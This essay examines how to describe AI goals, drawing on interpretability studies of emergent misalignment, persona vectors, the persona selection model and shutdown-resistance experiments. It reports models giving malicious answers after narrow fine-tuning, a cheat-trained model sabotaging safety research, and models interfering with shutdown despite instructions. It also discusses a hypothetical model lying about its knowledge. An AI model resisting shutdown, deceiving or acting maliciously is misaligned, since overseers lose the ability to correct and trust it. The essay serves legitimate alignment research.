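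After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the recovered map fell from about 75% to 60%, but the model's next move became easier to read from its activations. Another probe, which predicted up to ten moves at once, got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The probe was better at predicting the first five moves together from activations recorded before reasoning, but it still got all five right only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from representing its surroundings to choosing its next action. The model may also have little need for a long plan, because it outputs only one move at a time.

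The recovered map explained many of the model's wrong moves, but the table shows that the model's moves fit the real grid better than they fit this map of its supposed beliefs. Depending on the size of the grid, 61% to 87% of the moves that were wrong on the recovered map were correct on the real grid. In those cases, the probe had probably missed something that the model had picked up. Some of the model's apparent mistakes about the grid may therefore be errors in the recovered map.

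### The useless key

Arghal and colleagues then added a locked door and a key to the grids. When the door blocked the way, the model always collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When they removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It made few wrong moves, and 75% of them took it towards the key. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a key on it. The model picked up this key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% when there was no key.

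One could say that the model has a second, weaker goal of collecting keys. The researchers conjecture that it learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. But the prompt also explained at some length how keys and doors work, and stressed that the model had to pick up the key before opening a door. A model aiming only to reach the goal might take the key as a precaution, especially if the route was no longer than the alternative. Running the same grids without that explanation would help distinguish these possibilities.

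Langosco and colleagues saw similar behaviour in an agent that had no prompt. It was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. This behaviour must come from the agent's trained weights, whereas in GPT-OSS-20B it could come from the weights, the prompt or both. The description "it is attracted to useless keys" is true of both systems, but it may be true for different reasons.

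### How finely can a goal be specified?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that experiments like these can ever identify a system's goal. One of their examples is a tennis player who might want to win a match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it within a certain number of minutes. Suppose she wins in 58 minutes. Let R1 be the goal of winning and R2 the goal of winning in under 90 minutes. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two goals after the match:

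P(R1 | match) / P(R2 | match) = [P(match | R1) / P(match | R2)] × [P(R1) / P(R2)]

If she would have played the same way with either goal, the first fraction on the right is 1, and an observer is exactly as undecided as before the match.

A better test is a match in which she is far ahead after 80 minutes. Suppose a player with goal R1 would then play safe 90% of the time, and a player with goal R2, who needs to hurry, would do so 40% of the time. If she plays safe, the odds shift towards R1 by a factor of 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25. If she plays safe in five such matches, they shift by a factor of about 58. The passable wall in CoinRun similarly created a situation where two goals led to different actions. But no match is likely to distinguish "win" from "win in under twelve hours", and we can always invent another condition that has never made a difference.

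Rajcic and Søgaard think that examining a system's internals doesn't solve the problem, partly because different mechanisms can realise the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights, though they concede that the type of classifier may explain the result. But the classifier's failure shows only that the weights are hard to read directly, since someone with the weights could run each network on examples from both tasks and see which ones it sorted correctly.

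A defender of the mechanistic view can also reply that a mechanism sometimes rules out infinitely many goals at once. The maze network has no memory and its input image contains no clock, so its moves can't depend on how long it has been in the maze. Nothing in it could distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese within 100 steps from the goal of reaching it within 101, so we don't need to test each time limit separately, as we had to with the tennis player.

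Facts about an agent's mechanism can also show that observers have been choosing between the wrong descriptions of its goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so its goal seemed to depend more on colour than on shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to find out why.

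The agents receive each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow has high numbers in both the red and green grids. On a black background, an agent that has learned to find the yellow line in the green grid can't see a red line, and a green line looks the same to it as the line from its training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents the same way except for the random seed, which set their initial weights and the mazes they saw. Some agents strongly preferred a red line to a green one, about as many strongly preferred green, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between these lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line.

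For many of these agents, "it goes to whatever shows up in the green grid" may be more accurate than either "it wants yellow things" or "it wants lines". Ramanauskas and Şimşek worked this out from the agents' choices and the format of the pictures, without examining any activations. So a fact about the mechanism can settle how to describe a goal even when the evidence for that fact comes from behaviour. Their explanation is incomplete, because one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it also cared about shape.

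Part of Rajcic and Søgaard's objection still holds. If a mechanism doesn't respond to the difference between two goals, we can't learn which one to name by looking inside it. Any sharp description will also be an approximation when the mechanism responds by degrees, as the maze network does to distance. They conclude that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the model we have chosen for it. But some models fit much better than others, and how well they fit depends on the system. "Wants the cheese" and "wants the cheese when it is close" are both defensible descriptions of the maze network, but "wants to stay away from the cheese" is false.

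### Goals partly outside the network

Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that is looking for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. A second mouse could have exactly the same brain but have grown up in a place where the yellow things were lemons. If we say that the first mouse is looking for cheese and the second for lemons, the difference in their goals can't come from their brains. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the environment partly defines a goal. Their other examples include an astronaut on her way to the Evening Star, who is in fact on her way to Venus.

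One response is to give each mouse two descriptions. "It is looking for something yellow" is true because of the mechanism alone, and it is enough to predict which way the mouse will turn. "It is looking for cheese" is true because of the mechanism together with the mouse's surroundings and history, and we need it to explain why the first mouse ends up eating cheese. This refutes the claim that everything about a system's goals is inside it, but not the weaker claim that goals depend on mechanisms and surroundings together.

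GPT-OSS-20B depends on its surroundings in another way. Its weights were the same in every grid, and the model would have used them for a different task if the prompt had been different, so the weights alone don't make it true that the model is trying to reach the marked square. But the prompt affects the model's next move only through the activations it produces, so a base that includes those activations includes everything about the prompt that matters to the move. In the mouse's case, the difference between cheese and lemons never shows up in the brain, so adding more detail about the brain wouldn't capture it.

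The two kinds of dependence require different additions to the base. To say what a language model is trying to do, we have to specify the weights and either the prompt or the activations it produces. We also have to mention the cheese if we want to say that the maze network wants cheese rather than whatever produces the same pattern of numbers.

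## Whose goals are they? The assistant character and the network that produces it

A prompt can give a language model a new task without changing its weights. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, changes the weights and can affect far more of the model's behaviour than the examples cover. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some in favour of enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

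In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the training on four models. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
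| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, but by much less.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, money and cars instead of insecure code. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Rewarding a model for bad advice also produced the effect, although a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer.

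When we describe a language model's goal, we have to say what has the goal as well as what the goal is. A language model can write convincing dialogue for a murderer in a novel, and nobody concludes from the dialogue that the model wants to kill. The natural description of these models is that they now want to harm people, but it doesn't specify whether the network or the assistant character has that goal.

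### Features named after characters

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large stock. Each feature has a direction, a fixed list of numbers d that researchers can add to the activations h at one layer. Steering replaces h with

h′ = h + αd,

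where α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the activations the other way. The search had four steps.

1. The researchers ran the model on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and measured how much the average activation of each of 2.1 million features had risen.
2. They selected 1,000 features with large increases and steered the original model with each in turn.
3. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
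4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly, and named the features accordingly.

The feature with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get around a chatbot's rules by having it play a character. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

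Chen and colleagues, whose research Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises, started from the name of a trait, such as "evil", and a description of it. An automated procedure then wrote prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. When the researchers added the evil vector, the model began to talk about unethical acts. The sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent facts.

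Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested how general these patterns are, using four models from three families. Models fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and the subject. A copy of Gemma 3 27B without this fine-tuning gave misaligned answers 62% of the time when steered with a single feature that responds to attempts to unlock an "evil" mode. Subtracting one feature from misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B lowered their rate of misaligned answers to about 1%.

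However, only about a fifth of the features that the researchers had selected as likely causes produced misalignment at all. In Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, the features that best produced it did not consistently remove it, so at least in those models, fine-tuning must have worked partly through something else.

### A trait description with a location attached?

In a comedy by Molière, a medical student explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to put people to sleep. "The model gives evil answers because its evil direction is active" can sound like the same kind of explanation, one that repeats the original description of the model's character and adds only a location in the network.

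Persona vectors are the most open to this complaint because researchers use words for traits to extract them. *Steering at the Source* (2026) lists prompts for extracting a vector for evil. Some tell the model that it is an evil assistant and should take satisfaction in human suffering, and others tell it to be ethical and kind. The vector is the difference between the model's activations when it follows one set of instructions and when it follows the other. Researchers often use words for traits again to evaluate the steered answers. Wang et al. and Vetter et al. both had a language model judge how misaligned those answers were.

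The best reply is that researchers can intervene on the direction and learn things they could not have learned from the trait description. When Vetter and colleagues steered three of their models with features picked at random from those that fine-tuning had shifted most, the average best rate of coherent misalignment was 0.2% or less in each model, compared with 2% to 5% for the features they had selected. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when just 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though the model's answers still showed no misalignment. Chen and colleagues also added the vector for evil *during* training on harmful data, and this left the model less evil afterwards. Anthropic's explanation is that the researchers had already shifted the model in that direction, so training no longer had to.

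The feature also helps explain why narrow training has broad effects. According to Wang and colleagues, the model learned to imitate malicious characters during its original training. Making such a character more active is an easy way for further training to make bad advice about cars more likely, but the same character gives bad advice about other subjects too.

The toxic persona direction is more like a switch than a whole mechanism. In the Sokoban network, researchers could follow activation from a box to a target and say which weights carried it. Nobody has traced how the toxic persona direction leads from a question about money to a suggestion to rob a bank, and Wang and colleagues say this may require studying the network's circuits. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) suggest that persona vectors are "gateway features", which determine which of many existing paths through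 the network are active. They point out that a simple form of fine-tuning can amount to adding a constant multiple of a persona vector at every step, in which case it is the same operation as steering. They also cite evidence that steering works best in the middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones, as we would expect if the paths have been selected by then.

Even this partial account was enough to revise the description "it has become evil". Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did. Wang and colleagues also found that models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and that a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in the models trained on obviously wrong advice. Some of what looked like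 malice may therefore be closer to mockery. No single feature exactly reproduced the behavior of any of the fine-tuned models.

More generally, the complaint about vocabulary is that we can identify a mechanism only by what it is a mechanism for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a sound. The chest wall is part of the mechanism by which a doctor hears the heartbeat, but not part of the mechanism that moves the blood, and we cannot learn which one to study by examining the chest. If the same is true of networks, we need the concept of malice to say where the mechanism for malicious answers begins and ends. The character description would then help define the mechanism that is supposed to explain it.

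This is partly right. Researchers need a judgement about which answers are malicious to say which directions produce them, but they can find the directions without it. In one variant of their search, Wang and colleagues discarded the 44 questions and ranked features only by how much their activation changed on the fine-tuning examples. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A sinister label also does not guarantee a sinister effect, since most of the features that Vetter and colleagues selected failed to produce one. We use the vocabulary of character to choose which behaviour to explain, but we have to discover what produces it.

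### The persona selection model

Many of these features respond to characters in books and on the web. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) builds a general theory around this. A language model learns to predict text of every kind. To continue a story in which David is asked to recommend Linda for a job he wants himself, it has to model what each of them wants and believes, so it learns to simulate a vast range of characters, or personas. Developers then train the model further on conversations between a user and an AI assistant. According to the theory, this training refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

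According to the theory, a training example shifts the Assistant toward the kind of character likely to give that answer. Marks and colleagues compare this to updating on evidence, and Bayes' rule applies to a malicious and a helpful character as it did to the tennis player's two goals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of a malicious Assistant start at 1 to 99, that a malicious character would slip a flaw into a piece of code half the time, and that a helpful one would do so 1% of the time. One example of flawed code then multiplies the odds by 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, to about 1 to 2. If the user had *asked* for insecure code, both characters would supply it about equally often, and the odds would hardly change. This fits the results of inoculation prompting, in which researchers added such requests to the training examples and the model did not become broadly misaligned.

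The comparison between fine-tuning and updating on evidence is inexact. After 6,000 examples, a perfect reasoner would be certain that the Assistant was malicious, yet most answers from the misaligned models that Vetter and colleagues trained were not misaligned. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict version, in which the two are the same, is somewhat too strong.

A more serious objection is that the theory might have fitted the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if the model had remained well-meaning, a supporter could have said that it had inferred a careless Assistant. Bayes' rule partly answers this, because the change in the odds depends on how likely each character is to write insecure code, not on how common such characters are. But nobody has measured those probabilities independently. Other results are harder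 to reinterpret. After researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, it said that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter summary of the theory, adds that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination.

An experiment by Vetter and colleagues also challenges the theory. They searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated the features behind misalignment, and found stories about villains and domination. Further training on these stories did not reliably bring out the malicious character, although one might expect it to if the character comes from such stories. Training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material had clear effects. A supporter of the theory can reply that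 a story about a villain is evidence about the villain, not the Assistant, whereas an answer to a user's question is evidence about whoever is answering. But the experiment doesn't show whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style made the difference, and only an effect of the format would support this reply.

### Is the result a single character?

The theory implies that a misaligned model's behaviour should be consistent in the way a person's is. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned separate versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. They then asked each version whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. The versions trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or advice to take up extreme sports chose the misaligned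 system in at least 96% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice chose the aligned system every time. Yet when the researchers took the worst of ten answers to each of 350 questions, the versions trained on legal and security advice gave harmful answers to over 90% of the questions, and the one trained on insecure code did so for 65%.

The same split appeared when the researchers showed each version one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. When its own answer was very harmful, the version trained on financial advice picked it 99% of the time, compared with 14% for the version trained on insecure code.

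Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some data strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those behind self-description. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the directions for the two sets of traits were nearly at right angles in every version, which fits this suggestion. But a malicious character might also lie about being malicious, and self-reports alone can't rule that out. Saying that the model hides its malice describes its goals differently from saying that it acts maliciously but has no corresponding picture of itself. Choosing between these descriptions may require looking at what is active in the model when it describes itself.

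Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning on harmful data also damages the model's ability to portray any character. They had models answer a questionnaire about morality, on a scale from 0 to 5, while playing each of 100 characters. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers. This rose to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after insecure code. The answers also became less repeatable. The four models' scores on the researchers' measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so much of the instability comes from fine-tuning itself.

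Inside Qwen3, they measured how many independent directions the activations for 1,000 characters varied along, using the participation ratio

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the amount of variation along direction i. If characters differ equally along four directions and no others, PR is 4, and if nearly all the variation is along one, PR is close to 1. It was lower after insecure code than before fine-tuning or after secure code, most clearly in the last layers. If Costa and Vicente are right, an emergently misaligned model is partly a villain and partly a worse actor, and "it wants to harm people" overstates how much of its behaviour comes from a coherent aim.

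### Does knowing the character suffice?

Marks and colleagues ask how *exhaustive* the persona selection model is. If someone who knew everything about the Assistant's beliefs, preferences and temperament could still be surprised by the AI system, the theory leaves something out. The theory is exhaustive if, once the character is fixed, nothing else about the network makes a difference to what the system does. This is Woodward's test of conditional irrelevance, applied to the character instead of the goal.

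If exhaustiveness required the Assistant's character to explain every error, it would be trivially false. Language models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and we learn little about the Assistant's character from that. Marks and colleagues compare this to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C because the author believes it. The Assistant's intentions may still explain what the system tries to do, even when the network's limitations explain why it fails. An aim that belongs to no character would count against exhaustiveness, and there are several views about whether such aims exist.

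On one view, the network is an alien agent that has its own goals and plays the Assistant only because this serves them. People in the field picture this agent as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, holding up a friendly mask. Such an agent could stop playing the Assistant in an unusual situation, so knowing the Assistant's character would not be enough to predict what the network would do.

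At the other extreme is what Marks and colleagues call the operating system view, in which the network is a neutral simulator with no goals. On this view, the network doesn't use the Assistant for its own purposes, just as the laws of physics don't use people. All the goals belong to the characters, and since the Assistant is the character in charge, understanding it is enough to understand the model's goals.

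An intermediate view adds a simple mechanism, which Marks and colleagues call a router, that selects characters. Suppose developers train a system to keep users talking. It might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. No character would have to want to hold the user's attention, but the system as a whole would behave as if it wanted to. A mechanism this simple would probably pursue only something close to what training rewarded, and the system would always sound like one of its characters.

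In one variation, a different human-like character is playing the Assistant and might distort the performance for its own ends. In another, the network is continuing a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt. The Assistant in that story would have no plan to change, so even a complete account of its psychology would not let anyone predict the change.

Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect the theory to be nearly exhaustive. Later training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has, and reusing a ready-made ability to simulate agents is easier than building a new agent from nothing. They compare this to evolution, which turned one set of forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. But networks trained from scratch have learned to play chess and Go without human examples to imitate, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't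 come from a character. The more training a model receives after it has learned to predict text, the weaker the argument from reuse becomes. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the theory is already an incomplete account of how AI behaves, and that relying on it for much more capable systems is risky. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete it is. They say only that it did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when this later training grew a great deal.

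### Alice, Bob and the Olympics

The difference between a character's aim and a system's aim is easiest to see in an example from Marks and colleagues. A language model has learned to simulate two characters. Alice knows about events up to 2025, and Bob knows only about events up to 2020. Developers then train the model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn this in two ways:

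- It always plays Alice, but an Alice who pretends not to know about the 2024 Olympics.
- It usually plays Alice and switches to Bob when somebody asks about the 2024 Olympics.

A user who asks about the Games gets the same false denial in both cases. In the first, a character is lying. In the second, no character lies, because Bob really doesn't know and Alice never answers the question. The network still contains the information but doesn't output it.

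"It is hiding what it knows" therefore means different things in the two cases. If Alice is lying, the sentence describes her goal in the ordinary way. In the case of the switch, it is false of both characters and can be true only of the whole system, in the weak sense that a system built to withhold something hides it. Someone who knew everything about Alice and Bob but nothing about the switch could not predict when the denial would come.

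Behavioural tests might separate the two systems. Someone could ask about the Olympics and an event from 2023 in the same question. Bob would know about neither, while the lying Alice would still know about the other event. But a more precise switch could use Bob only for the part of the answer about the Olympics. The better the switching, the closer the two systems come to behaving alike in every test. Only if they did would the truth about a system's aims depend on evidence from inside it. The internal difference should remain. If researchers could reliably detect the pattern that accompanies lying, they should find it active for Alice and not for Bob. Such a detector would also be a poor safeguard, because it would classify the system with the switch as honest.

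### A coin flip in the user's words

In one experiment, Marks and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect what the model writes when the Assistant isn't speaking. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says a coin flip will decide between two tasks. In one example, heads means calculating the probability that two dice add up to 7, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message breaks off just as the coin lands, and the model continues it. A neutral text predictor should favour neither side, but the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

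Marks and colleagues made 50 such inputs by pairing each of five tasks that the model prefers with each of five that it avoids, once with the preferred task as heads and once as tails. The model assigned a substantially higher probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task. The pre-trained model it was built from, which had learned only to predict text, typically assigned each outcome a probability of about 50%.

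This is good evidence that later training changed more than the Assistant's own answers, but each of the rival views can accommodate it:

- If there is an agent behind the character, the network itself has come to share the Assistant's preferences, and it tilts the coin.
- If the network is telling a story, it has learned to tell stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like.
- If the network is a neutral simulator, the Assistant's traits have leaked into its portrayal of other people, including the user.

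The result therefore excludes only the most extreme version of the simulator view, on which the trained model is still purely a predictor of text. Another observation counts against the most extreme version of the alien-agent view. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. An agent with strong goals of its own might show them when that formatting is missing, but the model mostly behaves like any predictor of text. There are exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which always changed the subject when it had to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax, even outside a conversation.

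Researchers might be able to distinguish between the explanations by repeating the coin flips while the model played a character with tastes opposite to the Assistant's. If the coin then favoured that character's preferred tasks, the effect would seem to come from whichever character was active. If it still favoured the Assistant's preferred tasks, the preference would seem to be built more deeply into the network.

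### Preferences that change with the character

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, ran a related test on what happens inside the network. They had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, and gave each task a utility score that best accounted for the choices. They then trained a probe to predict the score from the activations x:

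predicted utility = w·x + b.

The list of weights w is also a direction, which the researchers call the preference vector. On tasks outside the probe's training data, its predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The researchers also steered Gemma by adding the vector to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. Depending on which task they added it to, the model chose a given task about 1% or about 99% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

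These results are for the Assistant, the character the model plays by default. When Gemma played an evil character, the same probe reversed its ranking. It had scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones on the same topics, and now scored them 1.15 points above. A comparison probe, trained on a separate model that only encodes what a text is about, did not reverse its ranking, so the wording of the conversation alone is unlikely to explain the change. Steering along the preference vector also controlled the choices of six other characters, moving the average probability of choosing a task from about 5% to about 95%.

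Steering with the vector could also make the model choose tasks that went against the prompt that sets up the character, which is hard to explain if the vector only represents obedience to that prompt.

These results suggest that the characters share part of the mechanism for preferring things but use it to prefer different things. The Assistant's probe predicted the evil character's scores with a correlation of only 0.24, though the Assistant's own scores did worse, at −0.15. So we can't conclude from a strong activation along this direction that "the model" likes a task without saying which character was active.

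Gilg and colleagues also looked for preferences that stay the same whichever character is active, as one might expect if a single agent were playing all the characters. They found no clear sign of any. This is only modest evidence against the alien agent, because they tested a handful of characters on choices between fairly ordinary tasks, and an agent with unusual goals might have no preference between solving an equation and writing a limerick.

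### Which thing has the goals?

The cheese network was one network with one set of weights, and nobody had to ask which part of it was the seeker. A language model takes part in many conversations at once, on many machines, and can change character in the middle of any of them. Beckmann and Butlin consider three candidates for the thing that has the beliefs and desires:

- the model as it runs in a single conversation, whatever character it is playing;
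- a stretch of a conversation during which one character is active;
- the machinery in the model that produces a given character, wherever that character appears.

The case for the character-based candidates is that goals are more coherent within a character than across a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin discuss conversations in which a model gradually stops behaving like the Assistant and begins to say that it is conscious. If attributing desires is justified by its success in predicting behaviour, as Dennett held, it makes sense to draw the boundaries where predictions work best. Someone who thinks that desires must be internal representations can reach a similar conclusion from Gilg and colleagues' results, because what the preference vector represents as good depends on the character.

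The case for attributing goals to the whole conversation is that a new character has access to what the model worked out while playing the old one. As a model reads and writes, it stores some of its activations and uses them later. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted away from the Assistant. They moved the stored activations for the model's earlier answers back towards the Assistant without changing the text. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original activations and a language model with the edited ones. The character in the present answer therefore depends partly on stored activations from earlier answers, not just on the words of the conversation.

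On any of these views, we need much the same facts to predict the next answer: the weights, the conversation with its stored activations, and the active character. But the views differ on how to describe a helpful assistant that turns hostile halfway through a conversation. Either the same agent has changed its goals, or another agent with different goals has replaced it. The evidence about activations that Beckmann and Butlin report doesn't settle which description is right, and they conclude that all three candidates remain serious.

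## Shutdown resistance: replacing one goal description with another

In 2025, researchers found that several language models would interfere with a mechanism that was about to shut them down. Most researchers who have studied these experiments now prefer the explanation that the models' goal was to finish their work over another natural explanation, that their goal was to survive. They reached this view by changing the instructions and reading what the models wrote, without examining activations.

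*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The models had to request and solve a list of maths problems one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems (Thorstad, 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the most capable of the thirteen, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

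These rates depended heavily on wording. An instruction in the user's message to comply with shutdown lowered the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task lowered its rate to 67%. Its rate fell to 2% only with an instruction that shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Models obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, than when it was in the user's message. In the worst case that Schlatter and colleagues found, a model explicitly instructed not to interfere with shutdown interfered 97% of the time.

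### A wish to survive or unclear instructions?

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. They used a stricter measure: the model passed only if it requested the next problem immediately after the warning, and failed if it looked around first, even if it then complied. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version of the test | Gemini complied at once |
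|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| User says in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| User says shutdown takes priority over everything else, and explains how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but shutdown also means that a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after Gemini has finished the task | 100% |

The last two rows are the most informative. A model that wanted to survive should resist most when it faces being wiped, and should still resist after finishing its work, when a model that only wanted to finish would have no reason to. The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

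Gemini's written reasoning supported the same conclusion. Whenever it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote that it had to find a way to complete the task, or at least to avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that Gemini had two conflicting instructions and was unclear about which took priority.

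There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. First, the successful prompt both said what took priority and told the model to keep requesting problems. The researchers had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown, so part of the rise from 84% to 100% may have come from explaining how to comply. Second, a model that suspects a puzzle may not believe that anyone will wipe it, which weakens the fourth version as a test of a wish to survive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda allow that the models may have a mild preference for survival that clear instructions override. They claim only that this test is too sensitive to wording to reveal one.

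Palisade Research, which ran the original experiments, agrees that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, and says that it never claimed the models had a survival drive. It disputes the narrower claim that telling models shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions eliminates resistance, because some of the models it tested still resisted. It also warns that anyone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour.

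### Does protecting a task amount to self-preservation?

Some critics replied that the new description is no more reassuring than the old one. They appealed to instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals. Staying switched on is a standard example, because a system that is off can't finish anything. If a model resists shutdown so that it can finish its maths, its reasoning would also lead a system with almost any other goal to resist. If an instruction stops the resistance, that might show only that following instructions ranks above finishing the maths among the model's goals.

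Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing a task is worth 10 to a model, obeying a shutdown order is worth 5, and resisting gives it a 90% chance of finishing. Resisting is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than 5, so the model resists. If a clearer order raises the value of obeying to 20, the model complies, even though resisting is still worth 9. Its compliance therefore doesn't show that resisting has lost its value to the model.

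Thorstad sets out a general result of this kind, proved by Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. The proof doesn't require the agent to value its own survival, but it does assume that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it interfered with the button. A model that gives weight to obeying a shutdown order violates that assumption.

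Thorstad makes a similar objection to the informal argument. Staying on may serve one of an agent's goals but not its goals as a whole, so whether the agent resists depends on its other goals and how strong they are. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat the thing than leave it, but prefers to leave it once its owner has said to drop it. A model might likewise prefer finishing a task to stopping, except when someone has clearly asked it to stop.

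The DeepMind side answered by separating a narrow form of instrumental convergence from a general one. In the narrow form, a model protects the task it has just received because shutdown would interrupt it. In the general form, training has produced a model that tends to preserve itself whatever its task. The experiments fit the narrow form and provide almost no evidence for the general one. The difference matters because if users can set a model's goal with an instruction, they may also be able to limit how it pursues that goal. The critics replied that a model without a lasting goal could still be dangerous, because it could work out in each conversation that staying on would help with its task. By this stage, both sides accepted that the models were protecting an assigned task but disagreed about what the models would do in other situations.

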